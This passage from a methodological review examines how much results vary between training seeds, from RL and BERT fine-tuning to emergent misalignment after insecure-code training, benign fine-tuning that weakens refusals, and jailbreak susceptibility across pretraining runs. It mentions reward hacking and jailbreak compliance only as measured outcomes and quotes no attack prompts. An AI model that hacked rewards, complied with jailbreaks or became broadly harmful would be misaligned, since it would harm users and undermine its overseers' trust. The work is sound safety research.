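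In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) ran the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah under two names, "Algo1" and "Algo2", with five seeds each. They correctly treated the run as the unit of comparison, reducing each run to its average return over the last 100 test attempts. Algo1 still looked better. Welch's t-test, which allows the two conditions to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564.

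A valid test at the 0.05 level makes this mistake once in 20 comparisons, so a single example shows only that it can happen. Colas and colleagues therefore also measured how often it happens. They took 42 runs of one DDPG condition, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and counted how often a test found a significant difference. With five runs per group, Welch's test did so slightly more than 5% of the time and the bootstrap about 10%. The t-test on run scores thus held up fairly well even on a notoriously noisy task. Its slight excess may come from the shape of the data, since the 42 scores seemed to form two clusters. Two clusters are what one would expect if some runs find a good way of running and others don't, although Colas and colleagues did not trace the cause. (They also give advice on the number of seeds, starting with a pilot study of at least 20.)

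### Rankings and the interquartile mean

Many reinforcement learning studies compare algorithms on a suite of video games, with a few runs of each algorithm on each game. Researchers traditionally ranked the algorithms by their median score across games. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-examined published comparisons of this kind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They found that conclusions based on the scores alone often differed substantially from conclusions that accounted for the uncertainty of having only a few runs. They recommended reporting interval estimates and replacing the median with the interquartile mean.

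The interquartile mean is the average of the scores that remain after discarding the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. When there are several games, researchers first convert the scores to a common scale and pool every run on every game. The interquartile mean is much less sensitive to a single extreme score than an ordinary mean is. The median also resists extreme scores, but it depends only on the one or two scores in the middle, so it tends to vary more between small sets of runs.

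The interquartile mean is useful for describing an algorithm's typical performance, but it can hide the rare, badly misaligned runs that alignment researchers are looking for. Suppose eight runs have misalignment rates of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 40 and 45%. The ordinary mean is 11.75%. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest and two highest rates, which excludes both badly misaligned models, and comes to 1.75%. A team that cares about rare bad outcomes should report all eight rates.

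### Language models trained on mathematics

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which cites Henderson and colleagues' work, raised similar concerns about language models. It mostly varies the seed used in evaluation, where a finished model answers the same benchmark again with new random choices. This measures sampling error, not σ_run.

Variation between training runs is easy to confuse with sampling error, which is large on popular benchmarks. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems in AIME'24 and answers each once, its score has a standard deviation of 9 points from sampling alone. With 32 answers per problem, this falls to 1.6 points. Differences of less than 1.6 points between training runs are still hard to detect.

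Cao and colleagues sampled enough answers to see such differences. Their method, Cue-GRPO, changes GRPO to give more of the credit to correct answers that use a rarer approach. They trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 problems, using LoRA and groups of 64 answers, and tested it on 90 AIME problems with 256 answers to each. *Pass@1* is the average share of answers that are correct, and *pass@256* is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 256. The main experiment used seed 42, and they then repeated both conditions with two more seeds.

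| Seed | GRPO pass@1 | Cue-GRPO pass@1 | Gain | GRPO pass@256 | Cue-GRPO pass@256 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (main) | 7.6 | 8.6 | +1.0 | 47.8 | 52.2 | +4.4 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | −0.1 | 43.3 | 46.7 | +3.4 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | −0.5 | 44.4 | 46.7 | +2.3 |

Cue-GRPO's gain in pass@1 on the main seed, 42, disappears on the other two. The GRPO run with seed 42 was the worst of the three, while the Cue-GRPO runs differed little, so the gain came mostly from an unlucky baseline. Each pass@1 score rests on 23,040 answers and has a standard error below 0.2 points on these problems, so the three GRPO models differ by more than sampling error can explain. The average gain over the three seeds is 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.4.

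Even a careful analysis of the main seed alone would not have revealed this. Cao and colleagues compared the two seed-42 models problem by problem and found that Cue-GRPO gave 2.52 more correct answers per problem out of 256, with a 95% interval from 1.14 to 4.09. This is a pass@1 gain of 1.0 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6. On the other two seeds, pass@1 changed by −0.1 and −0.5 points, both outside that interval. The interval was computed by resampling problems, so it does not include σ_run.

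Cao and colleagues describe the method's benefit as most reliable with many samples, and they emphasize that pass@256 improves on all three seeds. This evidence is suggestive but thin, because the gains are four, three and two problems out of 90. In the main pair, Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO missed, with 12 correct answers in total, and GRPO solved four that Cue-GRPO missed, with six correct answers in total. A model that solves a problem on average once in 256 tries has only a 63% chance of solving it in a new set of 256, so several of these results could change if the same two models answered again.

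The statistical significance of the three pass@256 gains depends on whether runs are paired by seed. A paired t-test gives p = 0.035, while a test that treats all six runs as independent gives p = 0.22. Pairing lowers the p-value here because both methods did best with seed 42. But on pass@1, seed 42 was GRPO's worst and Cue-GRPO's best, so sharing a seed did not consistently move the two methods' scores in the same direction. With only three pairs, either pattern could be due to chance.

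Cao and colleagues also trained both conditions again with seed 42 for a separate set of comparisons. The second GRPO model scored 37.8% on pass@128, while the first scored 41.7%. They warn against comparing the two sets directly, and the second set used 128 answers per problem instead of 256, so part of the difference is sampling error. Still, the 3.9-point gap between two runs with the same recipe and seed is larger than the 3.0-point gain on pass@128 from GRPO to Cue-GRPO in the main experiment.

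### Settings with a small spread

Scores varied less between runs in other experiments. Li Chen and colleagues used three seeds to repeat their best recipe for training a model to click on screens. The highest and lowest scores were 0.9 points apart on screens like those in training, and 0.6 and 0.4 apart on two outside benchmarks. With three runs, the range is on average 1.7 times the standard deviation, so these ranges suggest a σ_run of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points. All of the spread comes from training, because the model always gave its most probable answer during testing and repeated tests of one checkpoint gave identical scores.

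However, all three runs started from the same supervised checkpoint, and only the GRPO stage varied. The spread therefore leaves out chance variation in the supervised stage, which matters because the paper's main comparisons are between different supervised stages. On the two outside benchmarks, the best model's lead over every model without GRPO, or with GRPO applied late, is larger than the seed spread. Li Chen and colleagues write that this holds on every benchmark, but on screens like those in training, the best model and the purely supervised model from the same recipe both score 76.5%.

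In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested VEPO, a method that pushes the model harder toward correct answers it considers unlikely. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights with GRPO and with VEPO, using the same three seeds for each, and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks with 32 answers per problem. Standard deviations across seeds were 0.40 to 0.60 points. VEPO's gains over GRPO on the three seeds were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for the smaller model and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 for the larger one.

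The shared seeds seem to have helped here. The smaller model's gains had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, compared with the roughly 0.8 expected if its GRPO and VEPO runs had varied independently. But a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. An estimate of 0.5 points is compatible with a true σ_run anywhere from about 0.3 to 3. The four conditions gave similar estimates, which makes the upper end of that range unlikely, and all six gains are several times larger than the usual spread. Fu and colleagues claim only that the result is repeatable in the setting they tested.

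### What makes runs agree

Run-to-run variation, measured in percentage points, is about the same in the VEPO and Cue-GRPO settings. The three GRPO runs in Cao and colleagues' experiment have a standard deviation of 0.57 points on pass@1, and Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs have standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.44. The conclusions differ in strength because VEPO's average gain of about 2.2 points is several times σ_run, while Cue-GRPO's gain of 0.1 points is well below it.

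A standard deviation in percentage points can also look small because training improved the model only slightly. Cao and colleagues' original model scored 6.3% on pass@1, and GRPO raised this by 1.3, 2.1 or 2.4 points, depending on the seed. The standard deviation of 0.57 points is 29% of the average improvement. In a set of ten DDPG runs on HalfCheetah, Colas and colleagues found an average return of 3,690 and a standard deviation of 1,086, which is also 29% of the average. The exact match is a coincidence, but the comparison suggests that language models look more consistent than simulated robots partly because all their runs start from the same capable model, so only the improvement from training can vary.

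The model's initial success rate probably matters most. In the first third of Fu and colleagues' training, 29% of the smaller model's answers and 42% of the larger model's were already correct, and only 7% and 1% of groups had no correct answer. In Cao and colleagues' training, no groups had equal rewards at the start. None of these runs was delayed by the lack of a first success. Li Chen and colleagues avoided that delay in two ways. The supervised stage taught the model to produce usable clicks, and the reward was higher for clicks closer to the center of the target, so even a group of eight misses could contain different rewards.

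The supervised stage can also go on too long. When Li Chen and colleagues started GRPO after 900 supervised steps instead of 100, the model's answers to a prompt were more alike, more groups had equal rewards, and results on the outside benchmarks were worse. They hypothesize that the first two effects caused the third but did not prove it. They also did not measure whether the late start made results vary more between runs.

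Run-to-run variation also depends on the type of score. An average over thousands of answers changes little when a model gains or loses a rare ability, whereas a single correct answer can change pass@256 by a whole problem. Fu and colleagues average over six benchmarks, which smooths the results further because a run that scores low by chance on one benchmark need not score low on the others.

Many alignment experiments lack these advantages. The behavior being studied, such as a particular reward hack, may be very rare in the original model, and its reward is often all or nothing. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, some runs learned to hack and others never did, so a single standard deviation describes neither group well. The mathematics and clicking studies also measured roughly the skill that the reward was training, whereas a misalignment rate measures something else. A team that borrows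 a σ_run of half a point from mathematics training will therefore probably be far too confident about a single run, whether or not reward hacking appeared in it.

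## Run-to-run variation in fine-tuning on fixed data

Supervised fine-tuning runs differ even though they all learn from the same examples and don't depend on producing a rewarded answer by chance. How much they differ depends heavily on the test. Much of the evidence comes from fine-tuning BERT.

### Four small tasks

The 2,100 BERT runs by Dodge and colleagues covered four tasks. The models had to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether one sentence implies another (RTE), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST). The standard deviation across runs was 6.1 points on MRPC, 6.9 on RTE and 10.1 on CoLA, but only 0.3 on SST. SST has 67,000 training examples, while the others have between 2,500 and 8,600. (CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, not percentages.)

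Because Dodge and colleagues trained every combination of starting weights and data order, they could hold one fixed and see how much spread remained. On MRPC, the standard deviation was 6.1 points across all runs. It averaged 5.8 among runs with the same starting weights and 5.9 among runs with the same data order. If the two sources had contributed equal and separate amounts of variance, fixing either one would have reduced the standard deviation to about 4.3. Most of the variation therefore came from the particular combination of weights and order, although some starting weights were better on average, and one set ranked in the top three on all four tasks.

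Controlling one source of randomness can leave nearly all of the spread in place. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) reports an extreme case in image classifiers trained from scratch, where changing only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points and changing every random choice gave 0.160.

### Why some runs fail

On the three smaller tasks, some of Dodge and colleagues' runs ended up about as accurate as a model that always gives the most common answer. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) investigated these failed runs in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* and tested the two explanations that researchers favored at the time.

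One proposed explanation for failed runs was that fine-tuning makes the model forget what it learned in pretraining. The failed models had become worse at predicting missing words, but restoring the original weights in about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to repair this. They had not learned the new task either, since their loss on it had stayed at about 0.69, the value for guessing between two answers at random. The forgetting therefore looks like a consequence of the failure rather than its cause.

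Mosbach and colleagues also tested the other explanation, that the datasets were too small, and found that the number of training steps mattered rather than the number of examples. They cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and trained 25 runs on each. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, no runs failed on two of the datasets and one failed on the third.

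The failed runs had vanishing gradients. The gradient shrank to almost nothing before it reached the lower layers, which then stopped learning. Successful runs also began with small gradients, but in the one that Mosbach and colleagues plotted, the gradients started to grow after about 70 steps and ended up nearly 100 times as large as in a failed run.

Mosbach and colleagues reduced the variation between BERT runs partly by restoring a correction in the Adam optimizer that BERT's standard recipe omitted. The correction multiplies the step size at step t by √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)/(1 − 0.9ᵗ), which is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and close to 1 after a few thousand. Without it, the earliest steps were three to six times too large. They also trained for 20 passes over the data instead of three. With both changes, the standard deviation across 25 runs fell from 25.6 to 1.8 points on CoLA,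 from 3.9 to 0.8 on MRPC and from 4.5 to 2.7 on RTE.

The RTE figures understate the improvement. Under the old recipe the average score was 50.9%, below the 53% from always giving the more common answer. Many of the runs had failed, which is why their scores were close together, so a small standard deviation does not always mean that training works reliably. σ_run also does not transfer well between laboratories. On CoLA, Dodge and colleagues had measured 10.1 points, while Mosbach and colleagues measured 25.6 with nearly the same settings.

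Failed runs probably still inflate some published estimates of run-to-run variation. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18.2 on a version of RTE, where the average score was 69.6%. Three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3% would produce that average and standard deviation, and a model that always gives the less common answer on RTE scores 47%.

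A failed run is easy to spot because its training loss barely moves, but other differences between runs don't show up in the training loss or the ordinary test score.

### A hundred models with the same score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples.

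On new pairs from the same collection, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer 93% of the time. All 100 were right on 66% of the pairs and wrong on another 5%.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In the pairs below, the first sentence does not imply the second, so a model that uses the shortcut gets them wrong. Each row shows an example of one sentence type and the percentage of such pairs the 100 models got right, compared with 50% for guessing.

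| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
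| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher with one of these models might have reported that BERT can't tell who visited whom, while another with the same data and settings might have reported that it usually can. Both would have reached the same conclusion about passive sentences, because every run failed on them.

McCoy and colleagues explain that the loss has many low points and the model is not biased toward any of them, so the starting weights and the data order decide which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues divided the 100 models by their scores on these pairs and got essentially the same two groups as when they divided them by the valley of the loss in which they settled. To make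 runs agree, McCoy and colleagues suggest using models with stronger built-in biases toward particular solutions, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

Alignment experiments usually resemble the HANS test more than the MNLI test, because their test questions differ in kind from the training data. Two runs can fit a dataset of insecure code equally well even though one has learned to write insecure code when asked for code and the other has learned to be harmful in general.

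A misalignment rate averaged over varied open-ended questions could, however, differ less between runs than McCoy and colleagues' results did. Their models had to choose between fixed answers, so a slight change in a model's leaning could flip its answer. Sentence pairs of the same type also share a structure, so their answers tend to flip together.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Arbitrary choices such as the seed then determine which of these models it returns.

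They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data reward a shortcut. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. One would expect a structural failure to produce the same defect in every run, whereas underspecification makes runs differ. Repeated runs therefore help to diagnose a problem as well as measure its size. In McCoy and colleagues' work, the results on passive sentences look like a shared defect, and the results on sentences with swapped subjects and objects look like underspecification.

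D'Amour and colleagues, who also replicated McCoy and colleagues' result, found the same pattern in many kinds of model. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated copies. The problem remained when they started from a pretrained model. Across thirty fine-tuned copies of a larger classifier, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast. In both groups, a run's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones, so a team could not have found the robust models by picking those with the best test results.

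Their experiment on gender stereotypes is closer to alignment research. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. For many professions, they then checked whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, and it depended on the seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning. They had not trained the models to have or avoid this behavior, and the task score barely predicted it.

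Some of the extra variation on special tests may come from the small size of many of these tests. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten skin-condition classifiers and found that their accuracy varied more on certain skin types than overall. For one skin type, with 437 images, a permutation test showed that chance could easily produce the extra variation in a sample this small (p = 0.29). Chance was a less likely explanation for another type, with 798 images (p = 0.03).

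### How much of the spread comes from the test set

Jordan argues that in standard training, nearly all of the spread between runs comes from the limited size of the test set, not from differences in model quality. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On the 10,000 test images, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points across runs, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

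He then split the test images into two halves. If some seeds produced better models, runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

This is because a run's mistakes are almost unrelated to each other. Of the 60,000 models, 36.2% got one particular image right and 60.7% got another right. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of the models would have gotten both right, and 21.83% did. A test score is therefore like the total of 10,000 separate coin flips, each with its own bias, so scores vary even when every model is equally good. After subtracting this part of the variance, Jordan estimated that the models' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images had a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points.

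He also proved that the variance of this true accuracy equals the average covariance between a run's errors on two randomly chosen examples. Models therefore differ in true accuracy only to the extent that a model that gets one example wrong is more likely to get others wrong.

For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derived a formula for the variance that comes from the test set, which is the average error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. It assumes that the runs are collectively well calibrated, so that when 30% of them choose an answer, that answer is right about 30% of the time. Mosbach and colleagues' improved recipe had an error rate of 33% on 278 RTE examples, for which the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They observed 2.7 points and attributed this spread to differences in how well the models generalize, but most of it may be test-set noise.

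The formula also fits McCoy and colleagues' MNLI scores. For three possible answers, Jordan's version gives a minimum standard deviation of about 0.23 points at an error rate of 16% on 9,815 pairs. The observed range of 1.2 points across 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. The 100 models may therefore have had nearly the same true accuracy on MNLI.

The same reasoning can't explain the HANS results. The average score was 19%, so independent errors could produce a standard deviation of 17 points only if the test had about five sentence pairs, and it had far more. Here the errors come in groups because a model that relies on the shortcut gets nearly every pair of that type wrong.

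Jordan names two exceptions to his argument. The first is unstable training. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy at 2.08 points for the large version and 0.21 for the small one. The second is a test that differs in kind from the training data. McCoy and colleagues used the small version of BERT, so the unfamiliar sentences in their test explain their result better than unstable training does.

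The spread can stay small even on an unfamiliar test. In Jordan's experiment with 1,000 image classifiers, the standard deviation of true accuracy rose more than sevenfold, but only from 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs to 0.257 on sketches.

Jordan's reassuring result also depends on long training. When he trained for four passes through CIFAR-10 instead of 64, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and he estimated that 0.52 points of this reflected real differences between the trained models. Alignment researchers often stop after a single pass. Their models start out pretrained, so the comparison is loose, but it would be risky to assume that his conclusion applies to their experiments.

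Even where the conclusion applies, one run per condition can mislead a team that uses a small test, because a difference between two scores may reflect which questions each model happened to get wrong. Adding questions reduces this problem, but accounting for real differences between runs requires more runs. A team that has several runs can repeat Jordan's check by splitting its questions in half at random and seeing whether the runs that score high on one half also score high on the other.

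### Larger and newer language models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied pretraining instead of fine-tuning, but their runs also shared a fixed collection of text. They assembled ten runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds. The exceptions were two runs of the largest model, whose loss had jumped suddenly during training.

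The models agreed less on individual questions. On two sets of science questions, the agreement between runs was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhou and colleagues saw a milder version in one of their reading tasks, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points but two runs gave different answers to 5% of the questions. Both results fit Jordan's picture of models that make different mistakes but about equally many. (Zhou and colleagues' own example, MRPC, must contain an error. They report that pairs of models with 90% accuracy were both right on only 52% of the items, but the overlap can't be below 80%.)

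Measures of gender bias varied a lot across the PolyPythias runs. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are too small or too poorly made to be reliable, and that the models' actual biases differ less than their scores. D'Amour and colleagues' results make real differences also plausible. Splitting the benchmarks in half would help settle the question.

The PolyPythias models are public, so other researchers can test a finding on several runs without paying for training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) found that literary texts moved a model toward its final weights more strongly early in pretraining, and scientific and technical texts did so more strongly later. The pattern broadly held across PolyPythias runs, including some that differed only in data order or only in starting weights.

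There is less evidence about fine-tuned large models, particularly about their behavior. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, describes the effect of seeds on measures of these biases as largely unexplored. It uses three seeds and records both the average bias score and the direction of bias that most seeds share.

### Three seeds of a Greek reasoning model

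Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted a model that reasons in Greek when it answers Greek questions. For several weeks they compared training recipes by their scores on 1,000 questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic. Then they used one recipe to train a 36-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The last column of the table gives the length of the model's reasoning before its answer.

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested format | Greek share of reasoning text | Words of reasoning |
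|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 1.00 | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 1.00 | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 1.00 | 152 |

The original model scored 77.2. The same training seemed nearly harmless in two runs but lowered the score by 8.5 points in the third. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every effect of data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been interpreting. One of those effects remained credible because it did not depend on single runs. Across 15 separately trained models, recipes with and without a second training phase, which added examples without reasoning to the mix, differed by 6.9 points (p = 0.0008).

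Test-set noise alone is unlikely to explain the spread between seeds. Independent errors on 1,000 questions would give a standard deviation of roughly one or two points, but the standard deviation across the three runs is 4.4. With only three runs, the 95% interval for σ_run is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7, but even its lower end is above the spread expected from test-set noise.

As on HANS, the errors came in groups. The overall score is an average over the three subjects, so the fall of 20.6 points in logic accounts for 6.9 points of the 7.5-point difference between seeds 42 and 43. Each logic question asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that changing the seed once lowered the share of true statements that a model labeled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two kinds of statement stayed the same. The drop occurred because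 the model answered "unknown" instead of "true".

The reasoning stayed in Greek in all three runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that behavioral measures are stable while accuracy is not, but they acknowledge that a measure already at its maximum has little room to vary. They consider the length of the reasoning better evidence, but relative to its average, length varied about as much as accuracy (7% against 6%). The rate of failure to use the requested format, also a behavioral measure, ranged from 3% to 41%.

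The measures differ more clearly in how far training moved them. The original model never reasoned in Greek on these questions and typically wrote about 1,010 words of reasoning. Every run shortened the reasoning by more than 850 words, about 80 times the standard deviation between runs, whereas the average change in accuracy was smaller than one standard deviation. Any one of the three runs alone would have led to the same conclusions about language and length, but the conclusion about accuracy would have depended on the run.

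A training method therefore has no single σ_run that a team can look up. The scores of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point on one test, 1 point on passive sentences and 17 points on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. A team that reports a misalignment rate needs to know how much that rate varies between runs, which it can't infer from the stability of its training loss or coding scores.

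## Run-to-run variation in safety and misalignment results

Most of the evidence on σ_run for misalignment comes from studies with two to five runs per condition. With so few runs, a team can easily mistake sampling error for a difference between seeds, or overlook a real difference because all the runs cross the same threshold.

### Twelve models with two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with seeds 100 and 200. They gave every trained model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and sampled three completions of each. A judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. For each seed, they subtracted the insecure model's average score from the secure model's, so a positive difference means the insecure model was more misaligned. The p-values come from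 t-tests on the completions.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Difference, seed 100 | Difference, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
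| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | +0.29 (p = 0.289) | +0.24 (p = 0.376) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | +0.11 (p = 0.732) | +0.35 (p = 0.299) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | +0.22 (p = 0.287) | +0.18 (p = 0.387) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 (p = 0.274) | +0.28 (p = 0.265) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 (p = 0.151) | −0.48 (p = 0.653) |
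| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | +0.07 (p = 0.853) | no data |

Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment in a model consistent if the increase in misalignment is significant on both seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B meet that standard. Three other models show a significant increase on seed 200 only, which Schreiber and Goldstein call inconsistent. They conclude that emergent misalignment is far from universal among open models.

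### Significant on one seed only

One seed can give a significant result and the other a non-significant one even when the two seeds don't clearly differ. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the threshold on seed 100, with a difference of 0.99 and a p-value of 0.051, which implies a standard error of about 0.51. If the standard error on seed 200 was similar, the gap of 1.07 between the two seeds has a standard error of 0.72 and a p-value of about 0.14. The same calculation gives p-values of 0.07 for Qwen3-30B-Base and 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. So none of the three "inconsistent" models shows a clear difference between its seeds.

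Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein list as having no emergent misalignment, shows the strongest sign of a real difference. Its results of +0.33 and −0.37 differ by 0.70 (p ≈ 0.005). Even this is not conclusive, because the smallest of 11 p-values would be that low by chance about 5% of the time. A team that had used only seed 200 could have reported that insecure code made this model slightly safer (p = 0.038).

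Some of the comparisons also seem to rest on very few completions. With 720 scores between 0 and 10 for each model, the standard error of a difference can't be more than about 0.26. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base on seed 100 it is about 1.06, which is only possible if at least one of the two models contributed fewer than 50 scores. The other scores are probably missing because Schreiber and Goldstein left out completions that the judge classified as code. With so few scores, the lack of a significant difference on that seed is only weak evidence that the model stayed aligned.

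All these p-values use the completion as the unit, so they show only whether one insecure model differs from one secure model. With the run as the unit, there are only two differences per model, and a t-test on two numbers has almost no power. It gives p = 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and p = 0.05 for Qwen3-235B, the two clearest cases in the study.

Pooling the 11 models that have both seeds gives a better estimate of the spread. The difference between insecure and secure models has a standard deviation across seeds of 0.53 points, including sampling error, so the average of two seeds has a standard error of about 0.37. Qwen3-235B's average of 1.12 is 3 standard errors above zero, and Llama-3.1-70B's average of 1.53 is 4 above. Llama-3.1-70B, the "inconsistent" model, therefore has the larger effect and the stronger evidence. Pooling assumes that every model varies equally, which is doubtful,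 and it fits models with few usable completions badly. But it makes better use of the data than counting how many seeds pass a threshold, and it suggests that the count of two in 12 is too low.

The ranking of models was fairly stable. Across the 11 models, the differences on the two seeds correlate at 0.92, although the models at the two extremes contribute most of the correlation. Seed 200 gave the higher value for eight of the 11, which is quite compatible with chance (p = 0.23 in a sign test). If a seed put the examples in the same order for every model, that order might also have pushed many models the same way, and the 11 models would not be independent repeats.

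The timing of misalignment also varied between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein saved *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at intervals during training, and looked for the last one at which the insecure model was not significantly worse than the secure one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of 40 on both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 on seed 100, when the model had learned 97% of the insecure-coding task, and step 12 on seed 200, when it had learned 75%. A team that chose step 24 from the first run and reused it for the second would have gotten a significantly misaligned model. Part of the gap may be noise, however, because a checkpoint counts as safe whenever its p-value is 0.05 or more, and a small chance fluctuation can move it across that threshold.

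### Harmless data and five seeds

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how much this effect varies between seeds. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of two general instruction-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, that had no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, then gave every model 440 harmful requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

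Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, so a single run would have been enough to show the increase. The size of the increase was less certain. In the most extreme condition, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes through the data, one seed gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another 0.82.

Fraser and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so part of that 9-point range comes from random sampling rather than from differences between the trained models. With five runs, the range is on average 2.3 times the standard deviation, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4. Sampling 440 answers contributes a standard deviation of at most 2 points, which leaves a σ_run of a little over 3. This is probably too high as a general figure for the study, since it comes from the condition with the widest range.

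A σ_run of this size is small compared with the effect of fine-tuning but large compared with the other effects measured. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a team with only one model could have reached a different conclusion, as Fraser and colleagues point out.

### The model before fine-tuning

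Repeated fine-tuning runs usually start from the same downloaded model, so they can't show whether another model with the same pretraining data would have reacted differently. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took three billion-weight models pretrained with different seeds on each of 25 datasets, and gave every model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Each of the 150 resulting models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

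After correction for sampling noise, two models' compliance rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 when the models shared a pretraining run but had different safety-training seeds. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models came from different pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed.

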